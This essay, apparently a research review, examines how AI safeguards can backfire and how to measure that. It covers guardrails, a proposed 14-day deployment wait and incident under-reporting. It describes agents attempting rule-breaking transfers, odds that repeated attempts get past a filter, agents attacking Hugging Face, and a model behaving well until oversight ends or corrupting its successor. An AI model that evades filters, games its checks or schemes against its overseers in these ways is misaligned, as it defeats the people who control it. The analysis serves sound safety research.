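Some safety instructions increase the errors they are meant to prevent. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, put false claims into prompts and measured how often seven models repeated them. When the prompt also told the models to verify facts, six of the seven repeated the false claims more often, by 15 to 135%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the rate rose from 57% to 79%. By contrast, telling the models to state their true role almost completely stopped each of them from adopting a false identity.

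Aydin suggests that a model can check its own role but cannot look up outside facts. It can check a claim only against the prompt, which contains the falsehood, so trying to verify the claim makes it seem more credible. This is a hypothesis, and Aydin tried only one wording for each problem. The scoring might also explain part of the increase, because a model that repeats a claim in order to reject it could be counted as having adopted it. Giving the models a reliable reference source would test the hypothesis. If Aydin is right, the same instruction should then reduce errors.

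### Ethical instructions in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the broader claim that safety instructions can make whole groups of agents behave worse in some languages. In its simulations, ten agents play people in a locked facility whose managers order them to reveal sexual fantasies, punish one another and expel someone into freezing weather. The experiments varied the language and the number of agents instructed, always in English, to respect human dignity and refuse to take part in coercion.

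A program scored each group by counting keywords and punctuation:

harm score = private thoughts + sexual language − protective language

Each part is how many standard deviations the group's rate is above or below the average. In the first study, which used Meta's Llama 3.3, the English score fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instructions to −1.22 when all ten did. The Japanese score rose from −0.52 to 1.00.

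A larger study with the same model covered 16 languages. Fukui reports that the score fell in English, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese, and rose in Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese and Korean. But the increase across the second group as a whole was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the individual figures are inconsistent. Fukui lists an increase of 1.87 for Dutch, but the averages in the supplement rise by 0.19. For Italian, the two figures are 1.52 and 0.01.

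The scoring is a more serious problem. The two groups of languages differed significantly only in private thoughts, which the program identified by brackets or asterisks, and not in sexual or protective language. Agents had instructions to "internally verify" every response before giving it, so an agent that wrote these checks in brackets would have raised its harm score by following its instructions.

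The increase seen in Japanese didn't appear in GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model. Fukui acknowledges that English instructions in a Japanese conversation might cause the effect, regardless of culture. Fukui likens the result to risk homeostasis, but the simulations don't test whether the agents aim for a particular level of risk.

Simulated groups are easy to rerun, so they are useful for testing whether an instruction that works in English also works in other languages. But nobody in them is actually harmed, so the results depend on how well the score measures harm, and this score measures it poorly. A reversal is plausible for Llama in Japanese, but it is only an unproven claim for the group of eight languages.

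### Attempted and completed violations

A guardrail that stops bad actions can hide how often the agent attempts them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a test of two older open models on a simulated banking task. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only answer in text, but it often tried to break them when it had a working transfer tool.

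In scenarios that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer 82% of the time when the software blocked such transfers. A count of completed transfers alone would have shown no violations. In a separate setting where the software allowed prohibited transfers, Llama completed them in 41% of scenarios. Yu and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures as harm that the blocking prevented, but blocking can't explain the lower figure because it comes from the setting where nothing was blocked.

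*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a guardrail that prevented all violations of one type in the four agents tested. The agents' records of completed violations therefore looked identical, although their rates of attempted violations ranged from 3% to 24% of runs. Without the guardrail, the worst agent would have committed these violations about eight times as often as the best.

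Counting attempts can also exaggerate the danger. Sankar and colleagues recorded 1,702 stopped requests across two versions of their guardrail, but in the runs without a guardrail they found at least 33 forbidden requests that changed something. About a third of the stopped requests were invalid, and agents often repeated a request after a refusal.

### When blocking half the harm is enough

Defenders of guardrails can reply that blocking half the harm is still a gain, whatever the agent was trying to do, and for ordinary business tasks this is a good argument. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that 20 to 78% of unguarded runs broke rules that software could enforce. Its guardrails prevented those violations without making the agents less useful. In *NOMOS* (2026), a guardrail cut violations from 188 to 40 over 456 simulations without making the agents less active.

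The argument is weaker when an agent can keep trying and a single success does most of the damage, as with stolen model weights. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety filter. It caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of attacks hidden in material that agents read. If the filter catches each attempt with probability b, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − bⁿ:

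| Share of attempts caught | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 85% | 15% | 39% | 80% |

Real attempts to get past a filter are rarely independent, because a filter that catches one will often catch similar ones. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same request, so persistence is more useful to an agent that varies its approach, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did for days.

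A guardrail can increase harm if it leads people to take more risk. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions a month and a filter blocks half of them. The operator sees 50 harmful actions, concludes that the agent is fairly well behaved, and gives it three times as much work. The agent now completes 150 harmful actions a month, more than the 100 it would have completed with no filter and its original workload. The operator could have avoided this by checking how many actions the filter had blocked.

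## How to predict a reversal and how to detect one

The operator who tripled an agent's workload could have avoided the mistake by asking, before switching the filter on, what the filter's results would look like if the agent kept trying. Anyone who proposes a safeguard can ask such questions. The answers show what to measure, though not how often a bad reaction will occur, which was Hirschman's complaint about lists of such reactions.

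### Questions to ask before adopting a safeguard

The first thing to settle is which harm the safeguard targets and what would probably happen without it. After that, four steps find most of the likely problems:

1. List who or what will respond. This includes the developer's engineers and lawyers, its competitors, its customers and the model itself. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* argues that designers fit each safeguard to particular users in particular surroundings, and that agents break the assumptions behind safeguards made for people.
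2. Ask what the safeguard makes costly to reveal. If a finding leads to a lawsuit, a delay or a lower training score, expect fewer such findings whether or not the danger has fallen.
3. Check whether it changes the instrument people will use to judge it, as refusal training changes test scores.
4. Name the observation that would show it had backfired, and decide who will look for it.

Health researchers have already compiled long lists of what can go wrong. *Incentivizing performance in health care* describes 48 unintended consequences of schemes meant to improve performance. Published studies most often mention gaming, tunnel vision and fixation on whatever the scheme measures, but the people the researchers spoke to complained more about paperwork and low morale. A list like this can remind a planner of something they had missed, but it can also make a scheme look worse than it is. *Reports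 of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* collected views on paying for better treatment of high blood pressure, and found that many of the harms participants raised were worries rather than events. Some of the unplanned effects were good. It helps to mark whether each item on a list has happened or is only feared.

### A worked example: the waiting period

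Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would make developers wait before using a new model to help build a stronger one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version and may extend it over time. The company's promise, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars staff only from using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

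The purpose of the wait comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which Amodei (2026) argues that AI abilities should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. The targeted harm is therefore the damage models do when they become too capable for their developers to control them or prevent misuse. The wait is a reversal if more of that damage occurs than would have occurred if developers had used every new model immediately.

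**Who will respond.** The developer's researchers will carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much delay would remain:

| Measure | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
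|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | 126 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The figures also depend on developers applying the wait faithfully. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

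Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach the level of ability that matters. If all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days would then mean an offset of about 56%, and the offset for the 60-day wait would be 65%. These percentages combine assumptions from two sources, so they are only a rough guide. If other research continues during a pause, nearly all of the delay can be lost. Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

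Whether waiting could backfire depends more on competitors. If only careful companies wait, a careless one could reach dangerous abilities first. A federal law would deal with this inside the United States but not abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

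The model may respond too by behaving well until the wait is over. It could also do damage during the wait. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and a company that has to keep its strongest model out of research will probably spend some of that time testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model used inside a company might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor long before release. A ban on capability research makes it harder for the model to corrupt its successor but does little to prevent a rogue deployment.

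**Incentives to hide capability gains.** A rule that delays internal deployment only for significantly more capable models would give developers a reason to prefer tests that make a new model look ordinary. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them significant. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, with the last model that completed its wait. A checkpoint that was substantially more capable would count as new, and its wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a short fingerprint of its exact weights.

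annawang also considered making developers stop training during the wait, and rejected the idea partly because they would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. That version would have made testing itself expensive. A similar problem arises if the agency lengthens the wait after worrying test results. With a fixed wait, a developer loses no time by finding something alarming.

Developers would also have a reason to mislabel capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log all their computing, classify it by purpose and let an outside auditor check the result. They warn that companies could misclassify capability work without intending to deceive, because many projects serve both safety and capability.

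**A wait can distort the measurement used to judge it.** One way to judge a policy of waiting before using new models internally is to track how far a company's internal models are ahead of what the public can use. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton calculated that Anthropic's gap averaged about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. The calculation dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. A strict wait that barred nearly all internal use would push that date back, so the measured gap would shrink even if Anthropic had finished training the model just as early. Dating models from the end of training avoids this problem.

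To check whether the wait is slowing progress, an outside evaluator could date each new level of AI ability using tests that developers never see. If the levels came no further apart than expected without the wait, it would be having no effect. The wait would probably have backfired if a company with weaker safeguards took the lead because others were waiting.

The rule could also backfire if it ended suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that limits on the computing used for training lead to rapid progress later only if developers suddenly escape them and can largely catch up. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that a pause which ends before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period and may even shorten it. To notice this, the evaluator would have to measure how long developers spend at the most dangerous levels, since developers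 could reach those levels later but pass through them faster.

On this evidence, a partial offset is the most likely result. Nobody knows how large it would be, whether companies would use the extra time for safety work, how foreign competitors would react, or whether auditors could recognise disguised capability research. Careless competitors could still cause a reversal, but this is a guess without measurements to support it.

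The same questions apply to amendments. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous for building other models. *Beware delaying public deployment* supports part of this reasoning, because it warns against delaying public release while the company keeps using the model internally. But Patel's rule would strongly discourage a company from admitting that a model was unsafe to release, since it would lose the model for research as well. Public use might reveal that a claim of safety was false, but only after people had been exposed to the model.

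Another proposal would require companies to convince auditors that each model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects this to give false assurance, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and there would be strong pressure to approve one anyway. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare delaying deployment with limiting the share of computing a company spends on capability research. They slightly prefer the limit because it slows progress immediately, but would ideally use both.

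### Comparing results with and without a safeguard

Researchers can test a training method or a guardrail by running copies of the model with and without it and adding control conditions, such as the altered warnings in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This kind of comparison is harder for measures that apply to companies or countries, because researchers can't copy those as easily.

A developer can still introduce a safeguard to some teams before others, in random order. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, but if every team waits equally long, the company will struggle to tell what the wait changed. It could instead give randomly chosen teams the new model after 14 days and the rest after 28, then compare how quickly their projects advance. The comparison would understate the effect if the teams shared their results, as colleagues usually do.

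Comparing jurisdictions can also help detect a reversal. Suppose incidents fall from 50 to 45 in a state with a new rule, and from 40 to 30 in a neighbouring state without it. If both states would otherwise have seen the same drop, the rule has added five incidents. This method works best for rules about how people use AI, for example in schools or hospitals. It works badly for rules about training, because a developer that changes a model for California usually sells the same model elsewhere.

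If federal law set a single national rule, researchers could no longer make such comparisons between American states. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports this proposal, though neither of them argues for it as a way to preserve evidence.

Developers also need some tests that they never use in training or in deciding when to stop. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a developer that sees warning signs of misalignment looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again, until the model appears well aligned. Each attempt gives a faulty model another chance to pass the same checks. Suppose the checks miss 10% of faulty models, and every attempt produces a faulty one. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 −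 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A separate test, used only at the end, would still catch 90% of the faulty models that passed if it had the same error rate and missed different faults. The developer will need a new test after retraining in response to that one.

### Balancing measures

Hospitals often track a possible bad effect of a change alongside the improvement they want. *Implementing strategies to prevent infections in acute-care settings* recommends three kinds of measure, using pneumonia in patients on ventilators as an example. The outcome measure is how many patients get pneumonia. The process measure is how often staff take the breathing tube out early, which should prevent pneumonia. The balancing measure is how often staff have to put the tube back, since doing so often would suggest that they were removing it too soon.

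*Beyond Imaging Overuse* does the same for radiology. A hospital that wants fewer unnecessary scans counts how many requests have a clear clinical question, and also counts delayed diagnoses and urgent scans among patients whose scans it postponed.

A balancing measure usually looks for side effects. To catch a reversal in AI, it should look for the targeted harm in a place where the safeguard can't hide it:

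| Safeguard | Number that tends to improve | Balancing measure |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to report incidents | Incidents that companies report | Incidents that outsiders find and companies never reported |
| A filter on an agent's actions | Harmful actions completed | Harmful actions attempted |
| Closing loopholes that a monitor finds | Cheating that the monitor flags | Cheating that people find in work the monitor had cleared |
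| A wait before using a new model | Days waited | Time between one level of ability and the next |

People can game a balancing measure too, especially if their pay or reputation depends on it. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* describes hospitals that moved patients around to meet targets, and surgeons who became more reluctant to take risks. It also cites an American study in which hospitals with both public reporting and financial incentives improved more than hospitals with public reporting alone. So incentives can improve performance, but whoever collects the balancing measure should preferably have no stake in the result.

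### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

Reported incidents can fall because fewer incidents happened or because companies reported fewer of them. Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals, can help tell these apart by comparing two separate lists of incidents.

Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, and outsiders such as journalists and researchers list 30, of which 12 are also in the company reports. Companies have therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders know about, or 40%. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, and the total is 100. In general,

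estimated total = company reports × outsiders' reports ÷ incidents on both lists

After a new rule, companies report 20 incidents and outsiders again list 30, with 6 on both:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 40 | 20 |
| Outsiders' list | 30 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 6 |
| Different incidents on record | 58 | 44 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

A regulator who counted only recorded incidents would see a 24% fall, but the estimate suggests that just as many incidents occurred and that companies reported half as many of them.

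With lists this short, chance has a large effect. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version of the formula for small samples and a margin of error. Applied to these figures, the formula produces an estimate of 97 incidents before the rule (95% interval 65 to 129) and 92 afterwards (46 to 138). The true number could have fallen by half. Even the drop in the share that companies reported, from 12 in 30 to 6 in 30, could be due to chance. If every figure were ten times larger, the first interval would extend about a ninth either side of the estimate instead of about a third.

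The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that researchers can't test this directly. It gives the example of deaths at work in Norway, where if the police and the labour inspectors know about an accident, the doctor who fills in the death certificate probably does too. This positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Negative dependence has the opposite effect, and could arise if journalists concentrate on incidents that companies have concealed.

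Conspicuous AI incidents probably attract the attention of both companies and outsiders. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents are conspicuous, and companies report 60% of those 50 while outsiders find 50%. Of the other 50, companies report 20% and outsiders find 10%. The lists again contain 40 and 30 incidents, but 16 incidents are now on both, so the formula gives 75.

If this error stayed the same from year to year, a regulator could still follow the trend. But a new rule may change the error and so distort the estimate used to check the rule. Suppose that after the rule takes effect, companies report mostly incidents that outsiders have already discovered. They report 20 incidents, outsiders list 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The estimate drops from 100 to 40, although just as many incidents occurred.

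A third list helps researchers judge whether the other two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. For AI, the third list might come from customer complaints or cloud providers' logs. Another option is Chao's estimator, which gives a lower bound on the total. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* used it to count salmonella cases because dependence between lists affects it less.

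The lists also have to cover roughly the same kinds of incident over the same period, a condition that *Estimating the Total Number of Residential Fire-Related Incidents* sets out for house fires in Australia. And someone has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. If a regulator overlooked two of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise to 120. Matches are easier to miss when incident reports are short and vague.

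Two Swedish registers of workplace injuries contained 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, with 31,189 in both. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that another 13,522 were in neither. The simple formula would give about 16,100, but the researchers adjusted for workers' age, sex and country of birth to make it more plausible that the registers were independent. Under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs. The Swedish registers are far larger and more orderly than any list of AI incidents, so a similar estimate for AI incidents would be much rougher. It could still give a regulator reason to distrust a falling count.

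### Whether safety work as a whole does harm

Some arguments are too general for any of these tests. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety work does net harm because it lets AI systems grow stronger before they fail. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk helps her climb higher, so it makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

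1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something that we expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. They find the reasoning hard to refute. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous.

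Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists say failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, while causing damage takes no precision. They think using stronger AI to improve safety doesn't solve this. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and each lapse would be worse than it would have been earlier.

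Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs, but they argue that mitigation faces the same limits as prevention and that some damage can't be undone. They concede that a measure can both prevent and soften a fall. For example, handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea because they would let the climber get higher and also give her something to grab.

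Holists think that looking only at the first failure is a mistake, for one of several reasons:

- People might learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the argument applies again to every later climb, but admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks one bad fall would end climbing forever.
- AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They consider this a dangerous gamble.
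- If catastrophe is coming anyway, we should still prevent smaller disasters on the way. They agree that this case is complicated, but point out that preventing small disasters could attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that without safety measures, a failure causing 10 units of harm is certain, and that with them, any failure causes 50 units but happens only with probability p. The measures then increase expected harm only if p is above 20%. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that safety can ever be perfect, but a lasting risk doesn't make failure certain, and they don't estimate p. They also note that the argument works only if damage keeps growing. Once a climber is high enough that a fall would kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse, and chalk that delays it gives her more time to live.

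Their definition of failure also excludes the Hugging Face attack, because it killed nobody, yet OpenAI changed its training and containment in response. If developers can learn from small incidents, they don't have to choose between a disaster now and a worse one later. How much they would learn is unclear, since OpenAI had ignored several earlier warnings.

The same disagreement underlies the debate about waiting periods. Amodei is an optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. None of them concludes that safety work should stop. The pessimists want more delay. This is compatible with the climber argument,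 because a delay slows the climb. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives less formal reasons for doubt, including bad regulation, political polarisation, a false sense of security, and safety research that also makes AI more capable. It adds that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It still puts the chance that safety work has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, and describes that estimate as easily changed.

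Even a reliable figure for the whole field would be little help in predicting the effect of a particular measure, just as the average effect of all medicines is little help in predicting the effect of one drug. A useful question, drawn from the climber argument, is whether the measure will lead anyone to build or release a more powerful system than they otherwise would. A filter may well work like the climber's chalk if it leads a developer to release a model they would otherwise have held back, whereas a sealed sandbox for a model the developer was going to test anyway does not.
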